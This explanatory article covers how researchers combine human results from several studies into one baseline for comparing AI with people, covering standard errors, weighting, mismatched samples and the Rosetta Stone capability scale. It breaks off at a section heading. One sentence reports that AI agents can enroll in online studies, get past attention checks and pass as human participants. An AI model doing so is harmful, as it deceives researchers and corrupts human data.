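# Combining human results from different studies into one reference for comparing AI with people

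## Why a human reference is often assembled from several studies

A human reference is a figure for how well people perform a task, which researchers compare with an AI system's score on the same task. It is usually a single number, such as 80% correct, and careful researchers also give an interval that shows how uncertain it is. Papers that introduce AI benchmarks (fixed sets of test items for comparing systems) mostly call it a human baseline. Some teams test people themselves, but many take the figure from other researchers' published studies, which often disagree or report their results in different amounts of detail.

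An AI score is hard to interpret without human results to compare it with. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a policy research group, made this point in 2026 about a scale that ranks AI models by estimated capability. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.54, which meant little until the group placed human results on the same scale and found that specialists answering questions in their own field also scored 2.54.

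Some benchmarks use human results in their scoring formula. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents complete ten behavioral experiments in a web browser. It scored each measure of accuracy as Φ((x − μ)/σ), where x is the agent's result, μ is the human mean, σ is the spread of results between people, and Φ converts the value in parentheses into a number between 0 and 1. An agent that matches the average participant gets 0.5, and one that is one σ above the average gets 0.84. If μ is too low, every agent's score on that measure is too high.

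The choice of human reference can also change the conclusion about whether most models beat people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the same 960 questions about images to people and to 20 AI models. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they got 66.9% right, and 13 of the 20 models beat them. When people read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right, and only 6 models beat them. Few readers of a benchmark paper could tell which kind of human score it reports. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports on benchmarks of this type. They found no human evaluation in 52 of them, and in another 28 they found a human score but not the number of people tested.

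### Why researchers reuse published results

The direct way to get a reference is to give a large group of people the same test under the same conditions as the AI system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes doing this with a representative sample of educated adults. The obvious obstacle is cost. For *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) wrote 110 tasks in which an agent has to research a subject on the web and produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. They reported no controlled human baseline, because paying one independent person per task would have cost roughly $5,000 in labor for the whole set. With only one person per task, they also couldn't have measured how much people differ. Thirty people per task would cost about $150,000 at the same rate.

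Experts are harder to recruit. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design research experiments, recruited 24 researchers with directly relevant experience and paid each for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before the task began. Even so, the minimum was only two human attempts per task.

Another problem with new online testing, Fernandez and colleagues warn, is that AI agents can now enroll in studies, get past the questions meant to catch careless participants, and give answers that pass for human. Records from before such agents existed don't have this problem, which is a reason to keep using them. Fernandez and colleagues still plan to replace their borrowed human figures with results from people on their own platform, because the borrowed figures come from slightly different versions of the tasks.

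Even when human data are plentiful, the data for different tasks rarely come from the same people. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 language models with humans on 13 psychological tasks but found no group of people who had taken all 13. One group of 345 people had taken five of the tasks, and another of 409 had taken three. The team therefore took its human results from several studies, some covering more than one task, and the number of participants ranged from 40 to 522.

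de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, also went to the older literature for their human figures, and their account shows how much improvising this can involve. For a memory test in which people repeat digits backward, they wanted the norms of the Wechsler intelligence scales, but those are proprietary, so they used a study of elderly people instead. For a card-sorting test they cited three studies with accuracy between 70% and 80%, then settled on 77% because one of the three had reported an average of 58.9 errors in 252 trials. They acknowledge that precise estimates are difficult when so many studies have used these tests on so many populations.

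In *CogBattery*, Hou and colleagues mostly needed one source of human results for each of many tasks. Card sorting was different because several human results existed for a single task, and someone had to choose one or combine them.

Human results on AI benchmarks are also spread across studies. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on its successor, the original had no official human baseline for the hidden puzzles used in its competitions, only results from two testers, who scored 97% and 98%. *H-ARC* (2024), a study by outside researchers, tested 1,729 online crowd workers on the public puzzles, assigning five to each. They averaged 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the harder evaluation set. For GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions,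 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists two figures for experts: 81.2% from the benchmark's creators and 69.7% from PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited. A model that scored 75% would be below the first figure and above the second.

### Individual records and published summaries

Combining studies is harder because not every research team releases its raw results. Participant-level data contain a separate record for each person in a study, for example 40 scores for a study of 40 people. A summary-only study, also called literature-only, has only published figures available, such as "25 participants, mean 81, standard error 2". The 25 individual scores can't be recovered from those figures.

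Most collections of human results contain both individual records and published summaries. Of the 31 human baselines for accuracy in *CogArena*, Fernandez and colleagues computed 24 from participant data that the original researchers had released. They derived three more, all for a visual memory task, from statistics in a 2008 paper, because that study has no public archive. They set the remaining four themselves, as targets. Most of the human data in *CogBattery* are also individual records, but Hou and colleagues had to rely on published summaries for a task in which people bet on their own answers.

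With individual records, researchers can choose which participants to include in the reference. For a task about spotting fraudulent emails, Fernandez and colleagues used only the 99 of the 296 people in the archive who had worked under the same conditions as the AI agents would. Nobody could have separated those 99 from the rest if the original researchers had published only an average over all 296.

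Older psychology papers seldom come with such records. *Estimating the Prevalence of Transparency and Reproducibility-Related Research Practices in Psychology (2014–2017)* reports that raw data were available for 4 of 188 articles, or 2%. The rate is only somewhat better for well-known studies. *Populating the Data Ark* describes an attempt to obtain the data of 111 of the most highly cited studies in psychology and psychiatry, which produced unrestricted data for 15. Writing to the authors often fails too. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* recounts an earlier attempt to obtain the data behind 141 articles from 2004, in which 73% of the authors did not share, although all of them had signed an agreement to do so. Sharing has become more common since, but most articles still appear without their data.

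Dropping the studies that have only summary results available would often discard most of the evidence, and for some tasks all of it. There is some reason to do it, since the researchers who requested the data behind the 2004 articles later found fewer statistical errors in the papers whose authors had shared their data.

### Four studies of one task

In a hypothetical example, four research teams give people the same kind of test and score it as percent correct. Two teams release every participant's score, and two publish only summaries. An AI system then takes the test and scores 76%.

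| | Data available | Participants | Mean (% correct) | SD | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | individual scores | 400 | 62 | 16 | – |
| Study B | individual scores | 40 | 74 | 12 | – |
| Study C | summary only | 25 | 81 | – | 2 |
| Study D | summary only | 30 | 70 | – | 3 |
| AI system | – | – | 76 | – | 1.5 |

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores vary between the people in a study. Study A has a mean of 62 and an SD of 16, so if its scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the participants scored between 46 and 78. An SD also lets researchers estimate how many people reach a given level. De Langis and colleagues used the backward-digits test's mean of 5.4 digits and SD of 1.5 to calculate that about 14% of people could manage seven digits.

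The standard error (SE) measures the uncertainty of a study's mean. In a simple sample, it equals the SD divided by the square root of the number of participants, which for Study A is 16/√400 = 0.8. People in Study A differ a great deal, but the study estimates their average precisely because it has 400 participants. Hou and colleagues used the formula in reverse for the betting task, multiplying a published SE by √40 (for 40 participants) to get an approximate SD.

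A confidence interval uses the SE to give a range for the true mean. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true mean in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. In the simplest case, it extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed mean, which for Study A gives a range of 60.4 to 63.6.

The bootstrap gives a similar answer through repeated sampling. A computer draws participants at random from the study's records, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. It calculates the sample's mean and repeats the procedure thousands of times. For example, scores of 60, 70 and 80 might produce a sample of 60, 60 and 80, with a mean of 66.7. For Study B, the means would have an SD of about 1.9, close to what the formula gives. The bootstrap won't work for Study C or Study D because there are no individual scores to draw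 from.

The last term is the target quantity, or estimand, which is the exact human quantity that researchers want to estimate. Suppose 300 people at one site average 60 and 100 people at another average 80. The average across all 400 people is 65, while the average of the two sites is 70. Both are correct, but they estimate different target quantities.

### Three decisions

The AI system's score of 76 is higher than the human mean in Studies A, B and D and lower than it in Study C. To replace the four means with one human reference, a researcher has to settle three things.

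One question is what counts as the same measurement. The 25 people in Study C averaged 19 points more than the 400 in Study A. Perhaps they had more time, were university students, or got easier questions. Gaps this large occur in practice. V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, has a published human accuracy of 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' best result under any of their viewing conditions was 60.6%, on a sample of 96 of its questions with two answer options each. If Study C differs from the others in a similar way, its score of 81 may need adjusting or may not belong in the average.

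The remaining studies then need weights. Study A supplies 400 of the 495 participants and has the lowest mean. If every person counts equally, the reference will be close to 62, whatever the other three teams found. If every study counts equally, Study A gets a quarter of the weight, the same as Study C with its 25 participants. A researcher could also give more weight to studies with smaller standard errors. The choice depends on whether the researcher wants to estimate the average person in these four samples or the average result of a study.

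Finally, the interval around the combined mean depends on which kinds of variation it includes. The 95% interval for Study A ends at 63.6 and the one for Study C begins at about 77, so chance differences in who took part are unlikely to explain the gap between the two studies. An interval that covers only those chance differences would show how much the combined mean might move if the same four teams tested new people from the same sources. One that also allows for differences between studies, and so for what other teams might have found, would be much wider. A score of 76 could fall outside the narrower interval but inside the wider one.

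## Turning each study into a comparable mean and standard error

Before choosing weights for the four studies, a researcher has to convert each study's results to a mean and a standard error (SE) on the same scale. The researcher can compute both from the participants' records for Studies A and B, but has to work from the published results for Studies C and D.

### Scoring everyone by the same rules

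Research teams differ in how they treat missing answers, whom they exclude and what they count as correct. Two papers can therefore report different means even if their participants did equally well. Analysts who have the individual records can fix this by rescoring every dataset with one set of rules, ideally those applied to the AI system.

Missing answers are the simplest case. Suppose a participant answers 18 of 20 questions and gets 15 right. The score is 75% if blanks count as wrong and 83% if they are excluded. Hou and colleagues counted both missing human answers and invalid model answers as wrong when they studied how scores on different tasks correlate. Either rule is defensible, but using different rules for two studies would create a gap between their scores unrelated to ability.

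A researcher can also calculate how much the missing answers could matter. Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) did this in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, which tests whether language models playing survey respondents answer as people do. If a share v of the questions have answers, and the average score on those is m, the average over all the questions must lie between vm and vm + (1 − v). For the participant above, v is 0.9 and m is 0.833, so the range is 75% to 85%. In their study, the model Mistral Small seemed to predict people's answers less accurately when it had more information about them, but the interval for that effect included zero once they allowed for unanswered questions.

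Exclusion rules need the same care. Kang and colleagues kept online participants who failed at most two of eight attention checks. Of the 100 people they kept, 84 passed all eight, so a rule requiring a perfect score would have excluded the other 16. If Study B's team removed careless participants and Study A's team kept everyone, that could explain part of the 12-point gap between the studies. A researcher could remove this difference in exclusions by applying one rule to both studies, provided that Study A's records include the attention checks.

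Published scores can hide differences in scoring. MMVP, a benchmark of paired questions about images, counts a pair as correct only if the person gets both questions right, and its published human score is 95.7%. Kang and colleagues' participants got at most 82.5% of the individual questions right. People who got each question right 82.5% of the time, independently, would get only 68% of pairs right, so the gap between the two results is larger than the difference between the published scores.

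The number of answer options also matters because it changes how often a guess is right. Kang and colleagues gave some people 192 questions with two options each, and gave other people the same questions with the original two to five options. Accuracy was 16 to 21 percentage points lower with the original options. A common correction rescales scores so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 100. Under the easiest viewing condition, it changes the two-option score from 73.6% to about 47 and the original-option score from 57.8% to about 44. This removes most of the gap, but the AI score then needs the same correction.

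Finally, the results have to be in the same units. When a count of errors becomes a percentage, as in de Langis and colleagues' card-sorting test, any SD or SE has to be converted the same way. With 252 trials, an SD of 20 errors would become 7.9 percentage points. Switching from errors to correct answers changes the mean but not the SD, as Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, explains in its handbook.

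### Averaging within each person first

Participants usually answer many questions each, and the order of averaging affects the result. Suppose one person gets 90 of 100 questions right and another gets 10 of 20 right. Pooling the answers gives 100 out of 120, or 83%. Averaging within each person first gives 90% and 50%, which average to 70%. If the goal is to measure the average person's performance, 70% is the right figure, because pooling gives the first person five times the weight of the second. Chidichimo and colleagues average within each person first for this kind of result.

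The SE also has to be calculated across people, not individual answers. Study B's 40 participants have an SD of 12, which gives an SE of 12/√40, or 1.9. If each answered 50 questions, treating the 2,000 answers as independent would give an SE of √(0.74 × 0.26/2,000), or about 1.0 point, roughly half the correct value. The answers aren't independent, because a strong participant gets most questions right and a weak one gets many wrong. We therefore learn much less about people in general from 50 answers by one person than from one answer by each of 50 people. *Testing the limits of past-adapted explanations by post-endpoint randomisation* (2026), a paper on brain recordings, rejects resampling single trials for this reason and resamples whole participants.

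The same problem arises with simulated participants. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compares AI agents with published human results and computes SEs by bootstrapping individual responses. According to the paper, these SEs ignore the dependence between responses from the same agent. They also leave out uncertainty about the human results, because the calculation doesn't use the original human records.

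A published SE may contain this error too, and a reader can sometimes catch it. If Study C's 25 participants answered 40 questions each, an SE over all 1,000 answers would be √(0.81 × 0.19/1,000), or 1.2 points. The published SE is 2 points, so Study C probably calculated it over people. An SE of 1.2 would have been a warning sign, since it would mean that participants' scores differed no more than they would by chance.

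### Converting published figures

Authors of summary-only studies report uncertainty in several forms. Two formulas connect most of them:

SD = SE × √n

SE = interval width / (2 × t)

n is the number of participants, and t is the number of standard errors the confidence interval extends on either side of the mean. For a 95% interval from a large sample, t is 1.96, so the whole interval is 3.92 SEs wide. For smaller samples, t is larger because the SD is a rough estimate, and any spreadsheet can calculate it from the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Cochrane expects studies to have used this distribution for groups smaller than about 60, and recommends assuming they did if the method is unclear for groups between 60 and 100.

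Suppose Study D had reported only a mean of 70 for 30 people, with a 95% interval of 63.9 to 76.1. The interval is 12.2 points wide and t for 30 people is 2.045, so the SE is 12.2/(2 × 2.045) = 2.98, which rounds to 3. The SD is then 3 × √30, or 16.4. Using 1.96 instead of 2.045 would have given an SE of 3.1, a small error. With five people, however, t is 2.78, and using 1.96 would make the SE about 42% too large.

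Before using the formula, a researcher should check that the mean lies in the middle of the interval, as it does in Study D, with 6.1 points on each side. If the two sides differ, the interval may come from transformed scores, such as logarithms, and the formula does not work. The interval must also be for the mean of one group, because an interval for the difference between two groups needs another formula.

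With these conversions, all four studies have the same set of figures:

| | Mean (% correct) | SD | SE | Where the SE comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 62 | 16 | 0.8 | individual scores |
| Study B | 74 | 12 | 1.9 | individual scores |
| Study C | 81 | 10 | 2.0 | published |
| Study D | 70 | 16.4 | 3.0 | published, or the 95% interval |

### Error bars without labels

Papers sometimes report "70 ± 3", or show an error bar on a chart, without explaining what the 3 means. If the 3 is Study D's SE, the SD is 16.4. If it is half the width of a 95% confidence interval, the SE is about 1.5 and the SD about 8. If it is the SD, the SE is 0.55.

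*Tip for data extraction for meta-analysis*, from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, suggests comparing the unclear figure with those from other studies. The SDs of 16 and 12 in Studies A and B fit the first reading best. An SD of 3 is hardly possible, because on a test of 50 equally difficult questions, luck alone would give people of identical ability an SD of about 6.5 points. The interval reading is harder to rule out, so a careful researcher would write to the study's authors or run the analysis both ways.

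People who combine studies often mistake a standard error (SE) for a standard deviation (SD). *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up* (Sandercock, 2024) cites a review that found statistical errors in 45% of meta-analyses, which are analyses that combine the results of earlier studies. This mistake was the most frequent. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* describes a case from strength-training research, in which athletes had improved their squat from 123 to 148 kilograms. To express the gain in SDs, the meta-analysts divided it by the SE of 1.7 kilograms instead of the SD of 7.7, so they reported an effect of 14.1 when the correct value was 3.1.

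Mistaking Study D's 3 for an SD would make its SE too small by a factor of √30. If the human reference weights studies by precision, Study D would then get 30 times the weight it should.

### Medians

Researchers often report a median instead of a mean when scores are skewed, for example when most people score near 100% and a few do very badly. If the distribution is symmetrical, the median can stand in for the mean. An SD can be roughly estimated from the middle half of the scores, which Cochrane says covers about 1.35 SDs in a large sample with a bell-shaped distribution. If a quarter of participants scored below 60 and a quarter above 80, the SD would be about 15. Cochrane advises against estimating an SD from the lowest and highest scores, because that range tends to widen with more participants.

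Newer methods estimate a mean and SD from the median and quartiles even when scores are skewed. Researchers then usually divide the estimated SD by √n to get the SE. McGrath, Katzenschlager and colleagues (2022) point out in *Standard error estimation in meta-analysis of studies reporting medians* that this formula applies to a mean calculated from all n scores, and that a mean estimated from three or five published numbers is less certain. In their simulations, the usual formula typically gave an SE that was too small, by about 70% in the worst cases.

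They estimate the SE by simulation. They fit a distribution to the study's published figures and draw as many simulated people from it as the study had. They then summarize the simulated scores with the same figures the study reported, such as a median and quartiles, and estimate the mean from those, as they did for the real study. After repeating this 1,000 times, they use the SD of the estimated means as the SE. With the best of the three estimation methods they tried, the typical error was below 2% in most simulations.

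SEs that are too small make studies seem to disagree more than they do, and can also change the combined result. When McGrath and colleagues reanalyzed studies of COVID-19 patients, the new SEs hardly changed the combined estimate for most measurements. The exception was interleukin-6, a blood marker. The estimated difference between patients who died and those who survived fell from about 41 to about 5 picograms per milliliter, because the studies with large differences lost much of their weight.

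### When no standard error was published

Some papers include a mean, p, and a number of participants, n, but no measure of spread. If the scores are between 0 and 1, the mean still limits how large the SE can be. Each score x satisfies x² ≤ x, so the average of the squared scores can't exceed p. The variance is that average minus p², so it can't exceed p − p², which equals p(1 − p). The SE is therefore at most about √(p(1 − p)/n). For Study D, the limit is √(0.7 × 0.3/30) = 0.084, or 8.4 points.

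The limit is safe but usually much too high. Study D's SE would reach it only if 70% of participants got everything right and the other 30% got everything wrong. Its actual SE is 3. The formula gives the right SE when each person attempts a single pass-or-fail question, because every score is then 0 or 1.

The alternative is to borrow an SD from similar studies. Study D's SE would be 16/√30, or 2.9, with Study A's SD of 16, and 2.2 with Study B's SD of 12. Both are much closer to 3 than the limit is, although 2.2 makes Study D look more precise than it was. Cochrane mentions two case studies in which borrowed SDs gave approximately correct results. It advises borrowing only if a small proportion of the studies lack an SD, and repeating the analysis with other SDs.

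Whether the larger figure is the cautious choice depends on how the studies are weighted. If they are weighted by precision, raising Study D's SE from 3 to 8.4 cuts its weight to about an eighth of what it was and pulls the combined mean toward the other three studies. A reasonable compromise is to borrow an SD from the high end of the similar studies for the main result, then check whether using the limit instead changes the conclusion.

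Both methods require the number of participants, which Kang and colleagues found is often missing from benchmark reports. Better reporting would make both methods unnecessary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers report a measure of statistical uncertainty with any human baseline, along with any important differences between the human and AI tests.

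### What a summary can't provide

Even a perfect conversion produces only a mean, an SD and an SE. If the answer key turned out to be wrong for 4 of the test's 50 questions, a researcher could drop those questions for Studies A and B and for the AI system, but not for Studies C and D. The researcher also couldn't change how Study C treated blanks, or separate its students from its other participants. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for AI evaluators to publish results question by question, partly because such data help to identify faulty questions, and the same argument applies to human results.

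Results for each question can also show differences that don't appear in the averages. Of the 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested, 14 scored below the human mean, but every model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong.

A researcher can estimate percentiles from summary statistics only by assuming a shape for the distribution. Study C has a mean of 81 and an SD of 10, and a bell curve with those values would put about 3% of people above 100%. Since nobody can score above 100%, its estimate of how many participants reached 95% would be doubtful too.

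Summaries can sometimes be used to estimate more than a mean. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 language models to list properties of abstract concepts such as justice, and measured how closely the results correlated with people's. To interpret the correlations, they needed to know how closely two groups of people would agree. For one experiment, they had data from Kelly and colleagues that included every participant's answers. They split the participants into random halves 1,000 times, correlated the halves, and adjusted the result to the size of the full group.

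For two other experiments, by Harpaintner and colleagues and by Troche and colleagues, only a mean and SD for each word were available. Comparing the variation between words with the variation between people responding to the same word shows how reliable one person's answers are. A standard formula then gives the reliability of a group's average. With 24 people per word, for example, a reliability of 0.22 for one person becomes 0.87 for the group's average.

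Chlapanis and colleagues tested this second method on Kelly and colleagues' data, where they could use both. Agreement for abstract words was 0.941 from the summaries and 0.924 from the individual records. For concrete words, it was 0.929 and 0.920. The summary figures were slightly too high both times, but the best model's correlation with people was only about 0.38, so an error of 0.02 did not change the conclusion. It could matter for a model close to the human level. Any team with at least one set of individual records can run a similar test by converting a summary of those records and comparing the result with the figure calculated from the records themselves.

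### The same participants in two papers

Two papers may describe the same people, because a team publishes a second analysis or other researchers reuse a public dataset. Suppose a fifth paper reported another mean for Study B's 40 participants. Counting it as a new study would double their influence on an average of studies and make the result look too certain. Averaging two independent studies with an SE of 1.9 each gives an SE of 1.3, but these two means come from the same 40 people, so the SE should stay at about 1.9.

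Several results in one paper can come from the same people. Kang and colleagues, for example, measured the accuracy of the same 100 online participants under four viewing conditions. Entering the results as four studies would count each person four times.

Chidichimo and colleagues group sources that share respondents into one "study family". In their benchmark, two sets of questions from SAPA, an online personality project, form one family, and several survey experiments by Jordan and colleagues form another. When the team averages results of the same kind, each family gets equal weight, however many datasets it contains.

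If the records identify each participant, a researcher can keep the repeated results and still account for the overlap. *RINI* (2026) shows two ways to do this, although its repeated units are random seeds (numbers that start a computer's random draws), not people. Its three rounds of experiments produced 90 observations from 71 seeds, with some seeds contributing two observations. One analysis resampled the seeds, keeping both observations from a repeated seed together, and estimated −0.17 (95% interval from −0.51 to 0.15). The other averaged the two observations from each repeated seed, then weighted all seeds equally, and estimated −0.15 (interval from −0.48 to 0.18).

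A researcher who has only summaries can't use either approach. They can only look for papers with matching authors, dates and participant numbers, and keep one paper for each group of people.

### Majority votes and authors' estimates

Some figures labeled "human" score the most common answer to each question instead of averaging individual scores. If five people each have a 70% chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority will be right 84% of the time. With four people, and ties counted as correct, the figure is 92%. People often make the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller, but a majority score still measures a group and doesn't belong in an average of individuals. Kang and colleagues use majority answers, with ties counted as correct, to compare which questions people and models get wrong, but they calculate human accuracy by averaging over individual responses.

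Other figures are researchers' own estimates, such as the four targets that Fernandez and colleagues set for *CogArena*. Nobody took a test to produce them, so they have no SE and no number of participants from which to calculate an upper limit for one. A paper can list such a figure next to the human reference, but including it in the average would treat an opinion as a measurement. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers who rely on expert judgment instead of a human baseline to describe how they obtained that judgment and justify why it is a useful comparison.

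## Studies that tested different people or different tasks

Four means on the same scale can still measure different things. Study C's 25 participants might have been engineering students with no time limit, and Study A's 400 might have been crowd workers who had 20 minutes. Both results could be accurate, but their average would describe neither group.

### Why weights can't correct a mismatch

Suppose a researcher wants to know the mean score, μ, of adults who take the test alone in 30 minutes. A study's result differs from μ by chance, and also by a bias, b, if the team tested other kinds of people or used other conditions. When the researcher combines the studies using weights w that add up to 1, the biases combine in the same way:

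error from mismatch = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃ + w₄b₄

If all four teams allowed extra time and this raised every mean by 5 points, the human reference is 5 points too high whatever the weights. If only Study C's team allowed extra time, the error is 5 points times Study C's weight, or 1.25 points with equal weights. The researcher can remove that error only by correcting Study C's mean or leaving the study out.

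The usual weighting rules depend on the number of studies, their sizes or their standard errors, none of which measures bias. Weighting by precision can increase the error, because a study of several thousand unsuitable people has a tiny standard error and gets most of the weight.

Reweighting people within a study is more useful. Suppose 300 of Study A's participants never went to university and averaged 58, while the other 100 were graduates and averaged 74. Together they average 62. If 40% of the adults the researcher cares about are graduates, the estimate becomes 0.6 × 58 + 0.4 × 74, or 64.4. Statisticians call this poststratification. It requires individual records, or at least a published mean for each subgroup, and it assumes that the graduates in the study resemble graduates elsewhere. It can't estimate the performance of a group that wasn't tested, such as people over 60 if Study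 A had no participants of that age.

Using different questions causes the same problem. If Study B included only the 30 easiest of the 50 questions, its mean would overestimate how people would score on the full test, regardless of the weight the study received.

### Which differences to average over

Some differences between studies, such as the month of testing or which of two similar recruitment sites the team used, don't matter to anyone who uses the result of a comparison between AI and people. Averaging over these differences is a good idea because it makes the reference depend less on the chance details of any one study.

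Other differences, such as who was tested, change what the comparison means. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, has published scores of 81.2% for experts in the relevant field and 21.9% for highly educated people from other fields. The average of the two is about 52%. An AI system that scored 60% would be above that average, but far below the experts and far above the non-experts. Separate references for the two groups would show both gaps.

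Individuals and groups also need separate references. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports on a contest of very hard mathematics problems held by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and most teams solved between 13% and 26%. Together, the teams solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. Epoch AI acknowledges that "human baseline" is somewhat ambiguous here.

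Differences in time, pay and tools are harder to classify because they vary by degree. A few extra minutes might not affect scores on a vocabulary test but might raise them a lot on a puzzle. On any test of knowledge, studies that allowed internet access probably justify a separate reference. When it is unclear whether a study belongs, a researcher can calculate the reference with and without it and see whether the comparison with the AI system changes.

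Papers often leave out the details needed for these decisions. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a checklist to review 115 human baselines. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI.

We assume that every team in the four-study example recruited adults from the general public, used the same questions and time limit, and allowed no tools. The studies then belong in one reference, even though their means differ.

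### Human groups on the Rosetta Stone scale

An analysis from March 2026 shows what can happen when different groups of people take different tests. It builds on a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, developed to compare AI models that have never taken the same benchmark. The method gives each model one number for capability, C, and each benchmark one number for difficulty, D, plus a slope, a, for how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

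score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty by fitting them to existing results from about 200 models on about 40 benchmarks. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, a much weaker model near zero, and a much stronger one near 100%.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* includes groups of people in the same calculation as AI models, treating each group as if it were a model. It takes scores from published studies and sorts them into average humans (crowd workers and other non-specialists), skilled generalists (educated people working outside their field), domain experts and top performers. Majority votes and team results are placed in separate "committee" groups.

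The main analysis leaves out 8 of 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense or visual puzzles, because their designers made them easy for people and hard for AI. The remaining human data are sparse, with 2 to 4 scores for most groups:

| Human group | Scores available (% correct, except where noted) | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | ScienceQA 88.4; MMLU 34.5 | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | GSM8K 96.8; OSWorld 72.4; MATH 40; GPQA Diamond 21.9 | 1.54 |
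| Domain expert | MMLU 89.8; GPQA Diamond 81.2 and 69.7 | 2.54 |
| Committee of domain experts | PRBench Finance 79.6 (agreement rate); FrontierMath 35 | 2.97 |
| Top performer | MATH 90; GeoBench 90 | 4.53 |

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab also lists an average-human score of 79.7% on TriviaQA among these inputs, although TriviaQA is one of the eight benchmarks it says it removed.

The groups rank in the expected order, but several of the scores are weak evidence. The expert score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, is an estimate by the benchmark's authors. The figure for PRBench Finance is the rate at which experts agreed with one another. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the skilled generalist is a single computer science student and the top performer is a single three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The General-Purpose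 AI Policy Lab's table of sources also shows that both MATH scores cover problems of all levels, whereas the AI models' scores are for level 5, the hardest.

The published margins of error don't reflect any of this. They show how far a group's capability could move before the model fitted the data 5% worse. That depends on the benchmark scores, not on how many people produced them, so a score of 40% from one student gets no wider a margin than the same score from a thousand people.

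The comparison with AI models is also dated. The strongest model in the database was GPT-5, at 2.81, between the domain experts and their committees. Claude 3 Opus was just above the skilled generalists. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimated from the trend in the leading models that AI passed average humans in December 2022, skilled generalists in February 2024 and domain experts in May 2025. It projected that AI would reach the top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. That interval treats the top performers' value of 4.53 as exact, although it comes from two scores.

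Models have improved a great deal since then. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public ranking based on the Rosetta Stone method. Hong also tested both models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organization expects of an employee. This result bears on a reader's objection to the Rosetta analysis, that average humans, generalists and experts are all still employable. The analysts replied that their claim covers only accuracy on well-defined technical questions. That is a fair answer, but a label such as "domain expert level" suggests much more.

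### How average humans came out above experts

When the analysts put all the benchmarks back in, the average humans ranked above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts. The cause was mostly which people took which tests. A few of the scores show the pattern:

| | SimpleBench | OpenBookQA | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 83.7 | 92 | not tested |
| Skilled generalist | not tested | not tested | 21.9 |
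| Domain expert | not tested | not tested | 81.2 and 69.7 |

SimpleBench contains trick questions that depend on everyday common sense, and OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions. The database has no expert scores for either benchmark, presumably because researchers saw no need to test experts on such questions. It also has no score for average people on GPQA Diamond, where most of them would be guessing.

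The calculation fills these gaps with difficulty estimates based mainly on AI models' results. SimpleBench was hard for AI, so it gets a high difficulty, and people who do well on it get a high capability. Suppose SimpleBench and GPQA Diamond both have a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. An average person who gets 84% on SimpleBench then has a capability of 2 + ln(0.84/0.16), or 3.7. An expert who gets 75% on GPQA Diamond has a capability of only 3.1.

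Now suppose each had also taken the other test, with the expert scoring 95% on SimpleBench and the average person scoring 25% on GPQA Diamond. Their abilities and the formula are unchanged, but with both results included for each person, the best fit is now 3.7 for the expert and 2.2 for the average person.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried something similar with its own data. The analysts gave skilled generalists and experts a made-up score of 100% on every benchmark where average humans had scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average humans. This supports the explanation, although the made-up scores assume part of what the test was meant to show. The average humans still ranked higher than they should have, probably because they had no scores on the hard benchmarks.

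Removing the eight benchmarks gives a more sensible order, but it also removes the tests on which people had the clearest advantage over AI, so the result describes only technical and scientific questions. Giving larger studies more weight wouldn't have helped either, because a score from 10,000 crowd workers on SimpleBench doesn't measure how crowd workers do on GPQA Diamond.

A later version of the analysis, from around the start of September 2026, keeps the human-easy benchmarks and estimates four abilities for each model and human group instead of one. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had scores, and the calculation didn't produce a single answer without further assumptions. The analysts therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every ability. That assumption is reasonable, but it means the order of the groups is no longer a finding.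 AI models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average humans but not experts.

### The dispute over ARC-AGI-2

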